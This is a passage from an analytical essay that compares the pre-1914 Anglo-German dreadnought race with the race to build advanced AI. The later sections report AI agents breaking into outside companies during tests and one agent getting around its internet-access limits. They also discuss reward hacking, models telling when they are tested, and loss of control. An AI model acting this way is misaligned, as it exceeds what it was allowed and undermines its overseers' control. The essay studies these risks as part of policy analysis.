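| End of 1912 | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| End of 1913 | 27 | 17 | 10 |
| July 1914, before the war | 29 | 17 | 12 |

Sources disagree about a few dates. Weapons and Warfare, for example, gives Britain eight ships by October 1909, because some authorities say the *St Vincent* entered service that year and others say 1910. Totals for August 1914 vary more. Germany commissioned the *Grosser Kurfürst* on 30 July, which brings its total to 18, and some lists reach 22, apparently by including unfinished ships. Britain also seized two battleships its yards had built for the Ottoman Empire, which would raise its total to 31.

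Germany never came close to overtaking Britain in dreadnoughts, but it stopped the British lead from growing between 1909 and 1911. The eight ships Britain ordered in 1909 then began to join the fleet. In Hansard (1913), Churchill confirmed that Britain would have a 60 per cent superiority in completed dreadnoughts on 31 March 1913, while the table shows nearly 70 per cent.

Both countries spent heavily on the naval race. The table below compares their naval estimates. The German figure for 1913 comes from the Stratford Evening Post's *Britain and Germany* (1913).

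| | 1905 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | about £33 million | £46.3 million |
| Germany | about £11 million | £23.4 million |

Germany roughly doubled its naval spending while Britain increased its own by about 40 per cent, but each increase amounted to £12 million to £13 million a year.

By 1913 Britain's naval costs were rising for reasons largely unrelated to the number of dreadnoughts. Churchill measured construction in "dreadnought months", the number of ships under construction multiplied by the months of work on each. The figure fell from 146 in 1912–13 to 134 in 1913–14. At about £100,000 a month, the drop should have saved £1.2 million. The naval estimates rose anyway because of higher prices, larger crews, work delayed from earlier years, and new services such as oil fuel, aircraft and wireless. Churchill blamed part of the increase on the German law of 1912, which had led Britain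 to keep more ships fully manned.

Britain could afford to stay ahead, but its ministers were finding it harder to agree on the cost, which caused a serious dispute in the Cabinet the following winter. Lloyd George again led the resistance, and according to the International Churchill Society (2015), Asquith advised Churchill to "throw a baby or two out of the sledge" to satisfy his critics. The estimates Churchill presented in March 1914 were still the largest the Commons had ever seen, as The Spectator (1914) reported.

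### The Mediterranean and France

Britain also kept its lead in the North Sea by reducing its fleet elsewhere. In 1912 Churchill decided to bring home the battleships based at Malta, partly to provide crews and ships to counter the new German active squadron. The Malta battleships were also becoming less useful there, because they were pre-dreadnoughts and Austria-Hungary and Italy were building dreadnoughts that could destroy them. Britain had begun making such ships less valuable in 1905, although other countries would probably have done so a few years later.

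*The Millstone*, a history of British policy in the Mediterranean, describes the debate within the government. Reginald McKenna, Churchill's predecessor at the Admiralty, thought the plan depended on an alliance with France and said he would rather pay for more ships. Sir Arthur Nicolson at the Foreign Office believed a new Mediterranean fleet would cost too much and preferred an understanding with France. The Cabinet decided to keep a fleet in the Mediterranean equal to the strongest local navy, not counting the French.

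France was meanwhile concentrating its battleships in the Mediterranean. In 1912 it decided to move its last squadron, six obsolete ships, from Brest to Toulon, leaving only torpedo craft to guard its Atlantic and Channel coasts. Britain and France had in effect divided the seas between them, although Britain insisted that each had acted independently.

In November 1912 Grey and Paul Cambon, the French ambassador, exchanged letters acknowledging that British and French naval and military experts had been consulting each other, and declaring that this did not commit either government to fight. If either country expected an unprovoked attack, or something that threatened the general peace, the two governments would discuss what to do. Churchill had particularly wanted the letters to say that the fleets had moved independently, but they did not.

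Churchill had seen the danger that summer. He wrote that if France could say it had left its northern coast undefended on British advice, this would probably decide the matter "whatever is written down now". He complained that Britain had "the obligations of an alliance without its advantages". Yet he had argued for the fleet movements himself, and he still maintained that they left Britain free to choose.

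France's claim on Britain was weaker than Cambon suggested. *The Millstone* cites the historian S. R. Williamson, who found that French naval planners first chose the Mediterranean in 1906 without a request from Britain. Raymond Poincaré, the French Prime Minister, admitted that the latest move was "quite spontaneous", but said France would not have made it without expecting British help against an unprovoked attack.

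On 2 August 1914 the Cabinet, still divided about entering the war, authorised Grey to promise that the British fleet would protect the French coast if German ships came into the Channel. Staying out would now have meant abandoning a coast that France had left open partly because it trusted Britain. Britain had refused to promise Germany neutrality in 1912 in order to keep its freedom of action, but within months it had given up some of that freedom to France. Ministers would have worried about German warships in the Channel under any arrangement, and the invasion of Belgium soon gave them a stronger public reason to fight.

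### Did the race help to cause the war?

Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023) studies the race as a case of competitive strategy. In its foreword, Phillip Karber points out that Britain won the battleship competition, but war with Germany still followed. A naval lead, then, does not guarantee peace. Historians disagree on the separate question of whether the race made war more likely.

The case that it did rests mainly on British policy. Germany built a large fleet within a day's sailing of Britain, and the British responded by concentrating their ships in the North Sea and drawing closer to France. In January 1906 Grey had written that Britain was "more supreme at sea than we have ever been". *The Millstone* argues that after the 1909 scare he and his colleagues felt less safe and worried more about a French defeat, because a Germany that dominated the Continent could then spend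 far more on ships. Churchill warned of a situation very close to the one Tirpitz had hoped to create. If Britain let a rival navy come close enough to restrict its policy, he said in a speech reported by The Spectator, the situation "would unquestionably lead to war".

The opposing view is that the race had lost its importance by 1914. Germany had stopped expanding its programme, Tirpitz had accepted a British lead, and the two governments had worked together during the Balkan Wars. The crisis of July 1914 began with the murder of the Austrian heir at Sarajevo. It escalated because of Austria-Hungary's demands on Serbia, Russian mobilisation and a German plan to attack France through Belgium, and the number of dreadnoughts did not determine any of these decisions.

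Langhorne doubts that the improvement went very deep. He argues that neither the Haldane Mission nor co-operation over the Balkans changed the basic naval position. According to the notes to his article, Foreign Office officials read friendly German articles in 1913 and 1914 as attempts to separate Britain from France and Russia, which supports his view. The suspicion created by the competition in numbers therefore persisted after that competition had eased.

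On balance, the race helps explain why Britain entered the war more than why the war began. Austria-Hungary, Russia, Germany and France had reasons to fight that did not depend on the British navy, and a continental war could have started even if Germany had never built a battle fleet. But without that fleet, Britain would have been less hostile to Germany and perhaps slower to support France. It might still have fought to prevent a German victory, as it had fought other powers that threatened to dominate western Europe.

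Germany's shift from naval expansion to strengthening its army may also have added to the danger on land. Its army bill of 1913 alarmed France, which extended military service from two years to three, and Russia adopted a large army programme. German generals concluded that their chances in a war would be worse in a few years. Battleships took years to build, and the naval race had never given either side a comparable reason to strike before a particular date, apart from German fears of a British attack during the danger zone.

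HMS *Dreadnought* contributed much less to the outbreak of war than the naval race as a whole did. Germany's first two Navy Laws and Britain's settlement with France came before Fisher proposed the ship. The new type did make German parity look attainable, which fed the scare of 1909. But if Britain had kept building pre-dreadnoughts in 1905, it would still have faced a growing German fleet across the North Sea and had reason to move closer to France.

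## The same argument in the race to build advanced AI

People who want the United States to speed up AI development make much the same case that Fisher's defenders made for HMS *Dreadnought*. They argue that a rival will build the new capability anyway, so the leader should build it first. In AI, that capability is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable, and it might follow AGI quickly if AI systems became good at designing better ones, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion.

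Nobody knows when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since shifted to much earlier dates. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it already exists.

### Dreadnoughts and nuclear weapons as comparisons

Few writers on AI discuss the dreadnought race at any length. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, mention it in one sentence of an appendix, as a classic case study of technology and international relations. Comparisons with nuclear weapons are much more common. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, likens America's position to the one it held from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the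 atomic bomb.

The dreadnought may be a better match in some ways. Britain already led in the previous type of ship, other navies were working towards the next one, and private firms built warships and sold them abroad. But hardly anyone has worked through the comparison, so it needs testing feature by feature.

It isn't clear that countries are in an AI arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports the view of Paul Scharre, an expert on military technology, that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon that can be counted. He also finds that military spending on AI is growing too slowly for an arms race, and thinks the situation is closer to an ordinary security dilemma. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although they accept that it could include one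 in military uses of AI.

The British badly overestimated the German fleet in 1909, even though a naval attaché could count a finished dreadnought's turrets. An analyst in 2026 has to judge a rival's AI from imprecise tests and whatever the rival chooses to release.

### How supporters argue for building first

The best-known statement of the argument as applied to states is "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in contention, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Later that year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

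American officials have since adopted much of this language. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the United States as publicly committed to winning an economic and technological race. Ferguson reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that if America did not win in AI, "it's game over". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a similar claim from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the first country to lead in AI will keep extending its advantages until nobody can overcome them.

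In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) separate several assumptions behind these claims. AGI must be feasible soon. It must give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, or losing the race would be much less frightening. Another country must be racing or likely to start. They point out that the United States has no urgent need to race if China is not planning to build AGI quickly.

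AI companies make a similar argument about one another, with a less careful company as the rival. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement saying that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It also warns that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

The claim that someone else will build advanced AI is stronger for companies than for states. Only two states seem able to compete for superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If one American company stopped, others would almost certainly continue.

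But a government can stop companies in a way that nobody can stop a great power. When a company says a careless competitor will build AGI anyway, it assumes the government will allow this. That may be a fair prediction. Ferguson describes a March 2026 White House framework that asked Congress not to create any new body to regulate AI, and a June order that only asked some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review before release. But some people in the industry have helped make the prediction come true. A political committee backed by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigns against AI rules, arguing that they would help China.

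### The risk of provoking a rival

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited.

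They see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war, and each causes trouble for the case for racing:

1. The rival does not realise how important superintelligence is. But then it has no reason to race, and the leader has nobody to beat.
2. The leader keeps its project secret. This is probably impossible for something that needs so many chips and data centres.
3. The rival thinks it can win. But then the race is close, and the leader may lose it.

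Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a similar response but think it could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state knows that its rivals would sabotage any bid it made for AI dominance. This could range from secretly damaging a training run to bombing a data centre. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position. They also point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

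But the United States did not do it, and Britain never made the surprise attack that Germany feared during Tirpitz's danger zone. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect restraint over AI too. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's programme, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. They still think a state might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

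In these AI scenarios, the leader has to fear an attack meant to stop its project, because the project would put everyone else in danger, whereas in the naval race the weaker country feared an attack before its fleet was ready. Fisher could build the *Dreadnought* without worrying that Germany would bomb Portsmouth to stop him, since one ship could not decide a war.

The objection works best against people who make the strongest claims for superintelligence. Someone who only wants the United States to stay a year or two ahead in a useful technology does not assume that the lead would be decisive. A modest lead gives China less reason to attack, but it also gives the United States less reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

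### Whether the rival is racing

The title of a 2025 RAND report by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon describes the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think that informed states would face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table ranks the outcomes for one state in each dilemma, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

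| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| We race and they hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| We hold back and they race | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only in whether winning alone is better than having no race. Katzke and Futerman think winning alone is worse, because the winner could provoke a war, lose control of its AI, or see whoever controls the AI become too powerful for democratic government to restrain.

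A trust dilemma can still end in a race. If the ranks are treated as values and *q* is the chance that the other side is racing, holding back is worth 4 − 3*q* and racing is worth 3 − *q*, so racing is better whenever *q* is above 50 per cent. Two states that would both prefer to stop could therefore race because each believed the other was probably racing.

Such beliefs have been badly wrong before. In a 2022 essay, *Are You Really in a "Race"?*, the researcher Haydn Belfield described two American races against rivals who were not really racing. Scientists who had fled Europe urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but Germany gave up its attempt during the war. In the late 1950s American analysts feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and in 1961 they learned that it had only about four. The British made the same kind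 of mistake in 1909, when they took two early contracts as evidence that Germany was speeding up its whole programme.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear race nor public signs that China is trying to reach it first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of this story. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China, which is odd for a country that believes it is in a race for survival.

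This is reasonable evidence about China's public behaviour, but a government could hide part of an AI programme more easily than a battleship. China could also start racing later, and the authors warn that American talk of a race might push it to do so. China's racing would then appear to confirm the prediction that had justified the American project. Historians face the same difficulty with Germany's switch to dreadnoughts, because they can see only what Tirpitz built after Britain had gone first.

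China might not be in a trust dilemma even if it wanted a deal. Tirpitz seems not to have been in one over the number of German ships, since he kept building while Britain cut its programmes.

### What the leader has to lose

Britain gave up a large advantage by making 49 first-class battleships less valuable. A leading AI company gives up very little by releasing a new model. Its old models become less attractive, but its chips, data centres, staff and customers are just as useful for the next model. Admiral Richards's complaint about scrapping the fleet therefore doesn't really apply to AI companies, which lose less by going first than the Admiralty did.

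The comparison fits the United States better. Ferguson judges that China still trails the United States in nuclear missiles and in the quality of all types of forces. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an effective missile defence. If several countries had such systems, older weapons would lose much of their value, and the country with the best older weapons would lose the most. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat many of these methods, even if a superintelligence designed the methods.

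A smaller version of this has already happened in computer security. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Systems that people had trusted for decades were less safe than they had thought, and will become still less safe when attackers have similar models. The United States and its allies run many such systems, so building the model first also exposed a weakness of their own. Anthropic did give more than 50 large organisations early access so they could repair their software.

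### How quickly others follow

According to Ferguson, Anthropic expected open-source models, foreign programmes and others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months. Germany commissioned its first two dreadnoughts in late 1909, almost three years after the *Dreadnought* joined the fleet. If Anthropic is right, AI leaders have a much shorter head start than Britain had.

Competition among American companies is even closer. When Ferguson published his paper in June 2026, he thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already have matched Mythos, but he still expected the United States to keep its lead over China for at least six months. A company can therefore be in a very close race while its country has a comfortable lead, so an argument about one race does not automatically apply to the other.

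A short lead is a poor reason to go first, because being slightly ahead or behind makes little difference. But months could matter much more during an intelligence explosion. If AI systems did a decade's worth of research in a year, a country six months behind might be five years behind in practice. The case for racing depends heavily on this possibility, which had no parallel in the dreadnought race, since having a dreadnought did not help British yards build faster.

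The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published the more sceptical view that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence. On this view, unless the advantage was immediately decisive, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

In May 2026 Anthropic called for the United States to lengthen its AI lead over China to 12 to 24 months, mainly by limiting China's access to advanced chips. It estimated that with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Chips are probably the closest thing in AI to the heavy guns and turrets that slowed naval construction. But Britain had no comparable control over Krupp, which expanded its gun works whatever the Admiralty did.

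### How a follower can copy

A German engineer who knew everything about the *Dreadnought* would still have needed a slipway, steel, guns and about three years to build a similar ship. An AI model is a set of numbers called weights, which a thief can copy. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but does not have to repeat the research or the training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study which found that companies might need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights.

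Competitors can also learn from a model without stealing it, by training their own system on its answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using this method, called distillation, illicitly. One example, from an online discussion that Parker Whitfill started, is a leader that uses each of its models to train the next. A follower with access to the latest model could use it to train a better one without paying for the earlier steps. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best models for its own use and releasing weaker ones, but it would lose some sales.

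Copying weakens the inevitability argument, because the leader's own work may let the rival build the capability sooner. Suppose China would need five years to reach AGI alone, but could steal an American model in two. An American project would then bring the Chinese system forward by three years. British shipyards had a similar but slower effect when they sold dreadnoughts to Brazil.

Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, restraint could only delay it, but the delay might still be very valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to control such systems.

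### Danger to the builder

HMS *Dreadnought* threatened Britain's enemies and, indirectly, the value of Britain's older ships, but nobody worried that the ship would act on its own and attack Britain. Aguirre (2023) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people who want to race to build AGI have assumed, often without saying so, that the state that builds it will be able to control it.

That assumption may be wrong because of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Developers often train AI by rewarding it for results, and capable systems find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that some systems already knowingly break rules to earn it. Developers also struggle to check what a system would do outside a test, because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested.

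The size of the risk is very uncertain. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none. But the more powerful people expect superintelligence to be, the more reason they have to take the danger seriously. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it.

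This changes the calculation of when to go first. In the earlier naval example, the leader's position was worth 1 if no rival built the new type, 0.8 if the leader went first and 0.6 if it followed. Now let *r* be the chance that the leader loses control of its system if it builds first, and *s* the chance that the rival does if the rival builds first. In either case the loss is total, and everyone gets 0. Going first is better when the chance *p* that the rival would build anyway satisfies:

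*p* > [1 − 0.8(1 − *r*)] / [1 − 0.6(1 − *s*)]

The table gives this threshold for a few invented risks. The last column uses 0.2 instead of 0.6, for people who think falling behind would be a disaster.

| Risk if the leader builds first (*r*) | Risk if the rival builds first (*s*) | Threshold if following is worth 0.6 | Threshold if following is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
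| 20% | 20% | 69% | 43% |
| 10% | 30% | 48% | 33% |
| 30% | 30% | 76% | 51% |

When both sides are equally likely to lose control, the leader needs to be much more confident that the rival would build anyway. The third row represents the argument about a less careful rival, with the leader's risk only a third of the rival's. The danger of losing control then hardly raises the threshold and can even lower it slightly. In the last row, the leader hurries and becomes as careless as the rival.

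The final column shows why some people would race even at a high risk. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as losing control of AI can accept a large chance of losing control to avoid Chinese dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and colleagues compare this reasoning with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, and that if several powers did so, it would amount to "global Russian roulette".

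The formula also makes the argument about careless rivals look stronger than it is, because it includes only the risk from whichever country builds first. If the second country builds too, the world faces both risks, whichever country was first. The leader's greater care then helps only if the leader uses its head start to stop the rival, slow it down, or develop safety methods that the rival adopts.

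### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner answered that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, for example by spending extra time on alignment during an intelligence explosion. Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. On this view, the danger AI poses to the country that builds it is a reason to race, because only a country that is well ahead can slow down when it needs to without being overtaken.

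Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China will not attack first and will then accept American terms. It also assumes that an American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. Vice President J. D. Vance opened a speech in Paris in February 2025 by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Three months later, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule on AI exports because it would have "stifled American innovation". A different administration might behave differently, but a plan to gain a lead now and use it wisely later depends on who is in office then.

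The government would also have to know how large its lead was. If it believed that China was between six and eighteen months behind, a cautious official would feel safe using less than six months of the lead, perhaps much less. A single alarming report could reduce even that. Britain used part of its lead to save money when the Liberals cut the naval programme, then ordered eight ships at once because of a faulty intelligence estimate in 1909.

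Some proposals would put AGI development into a single government project. This would end competition from other American companies, but not from China. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether this is a good idea, but describes seven features that would make such a project safer. The project would set in advance the risk levels at which work must stop, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. It would need to make a positive case that continuing was safe to pass each checkpoint. A board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, could refuse to let the project train a new model.

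Staff would also have protected ways to report dangers, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe. The project would set up an internal audit and a group to follow foreign progress and plan for crises. It would research ways to verify international agreements and would limit how far AI could speed up its own development.

The plan's weak point is that the government would be creating the project mainly to reach AGI before its adversaries. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders to remain willing to abandon that goal if they cannot reach it safely. A board with binding powers from Congress would be more likely than an adviser to hold them to this. But its members would have to decide, as the British Cabinet did in 1909, how far to trust a frightening estimate of what the rival was doing. The President and Congress might also overrule the board or change the law.

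### What companies did in 2026

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

This is Aschenbrenner's idea applied to a company. Companies are most tempted to cut corners when a race is close, but the policy doesn't require a pause then, because nobody has a significant lead. If two level companies both followed such a rule, neither would have to stop, even if both thought their systems were unsafe. Anthropic can fairly reply that pausing in a close race might hand the lead to another company. That reply is strongest when the other company is much less careful.

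That summer, two companies paused part of their work anyway. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

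OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Late that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

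Both companies paused without waiting for their competitors to agree, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes slowing down alone impossible. But the August pauses set them back little, since two weeks is about 8 per cent of a six-month lead and both companies continued other work. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end and could set it back much further.

The companies also paused because their own systems had already done something they were not supposed to do. The Admiralty never had a reason like that to stop building dreadnoughts. Such an incident gives an AI company a selfish motive for caution whatever its rivals do, since it could be blamed, sued or regulated for the next one. But this motive only works if the early failures are small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the leader slowing down before anything has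 visibly gone wrong, perhaps for many months, while a rival catches up.

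## Attempts to limit the AI race, compared with 1912

The AI companies that paused work in the summer of 2026 each did so alone and could restart when they liked. That year, people in the industry and in the American and Chinese governments also tried to arrange something broader. By late November they had produced pledges, a system of audits and a promise to keep talking, but no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

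### What the companies asked for and promised

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

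In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi strongly supports the signers but points out that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement in the industry that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk going first. This sounds more like a trust dilemma than the prisoner's dilemma in the headline, since the companies would apparently slow down if they knew the others would too.

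Amodei followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, co-ordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global co-operation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. An evaluator with enough access could detect a company training a larger model than it admitted. This would be valuable if the companies had agreed on a limit, but they have not.

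On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they are hacking other systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports.

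Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Apparently, each company can therefore choose an auditor that suits it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is a little harsh on the audits, which could catch real problems, but a company could pass every one while training larger models as fast as it could buy chips. The signers did agree that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

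### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China began their AI talks as part of their trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue had taken place during the latest trade round, in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, was visiting Washington that week. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange would take place by November, according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily limited to superintelligence.

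On 10 November two American officials gave different accounts of progress in AI talks with China. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said there had been technical-level conversations but he had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).

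Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not explain what these would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but vaguer. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

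| Attempt in 2026 | Who is bound | To what | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nobody | The signers request tools for pacing AI | Nobody |
| Pledges after Amodei's essay, September | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own choice | Letting outside evaluators work inside the company | The evaluators |
| White House accord, September | Six American companies, voluntarily | Monitoring, audits and board oversight | Each company's own auditor and board |
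| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | The two governments, politically | Exchanging views and reporting incidents | Nobody |
| Military understanding, November | The two leaders, by word of mouth | Keeping humans involved in military decisions | Nobody |

The incident channel may be the most useful of the international measures. It resembles the exchange of naval information that Britain and Germany discussed before 1912 but never agreed on. For example, a warning that a dangerous AI agent had escaped from a company's test could stop the other country from mistaking the escape for a deliberate attack. Each government would still decide what to report, and might not learn of an incident in time if the company responsible didn't report it.

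### How the terms differ from those of 1912

In 1912 Britain began by asking Germany to recognise British naval superiority. The United States has made no such demand in the AI dialogue, although its officials plainly want to keep their lead. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk (Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). The two countries can share test methods without settling who should lead, because China remains free to catch up.

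They would have to face the question if they tried to limit development itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest American training run uses 10 units of computing power, the largest Chinese run uses 4, and both figures double every year. If both countries freeze at once, China stays at 4 and in effect accepts inferiority for as long as the freeze lasts. If they agree on a common ceiling of 12, the United States reaches it in about three months and China draws level in about nineteen. The United States would prefer the freeze, and China would prefer the ceiling. The naval holiday Churchill proposed was a freeze, and Germany never accepted it.

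Bethmann wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war in return for fewer German ships. Neither the United States nor China has publicly asked for an unrelated political promise in return for limits on AI. But the AI talks grew out of trade talks, and the leaders discuss them at summits alongside tariffs and Iran, so either side could easily link the subjects. If China asked for a promise about Taiwan, an American president would face much the same choice as Grey did over France.

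Access to American chips is a more natural request for China, but the chips would also help China break the agreement. For now, the United States is tightening access. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

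Trump and Xi have much more authority than the negotiators of 1912. Haldane could not commit the British Cabinet, and Bethmann did not control the German navy. An American president still has to get private companies to comply, but he has some power to do so. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Binding the next president would be harder. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a successor could drop an informal understanding.

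The leaders have also chosen not to use much of their authority. After Haldane left Berlin, the two governments disagreed about what he had offered, although he had taken careful notes. An oral agreement about military AI could lead to a similar dispute. Its scope is already uncertain, because Bessent referred in one sentence to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions".

Domestic opposition to limits comes from different people than it did in 1912, when the man in charge of building the German fleet led the resistance to a deal. In 2026 some of the people in charge of building the most advanced AI have asked governments for help in slowing it down. The strongest resistance in the United States comes from politicians and analysts who want to preserve the country's lead. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Before the September summit, *Xi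 Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned against deals that give up lasting American advantages.

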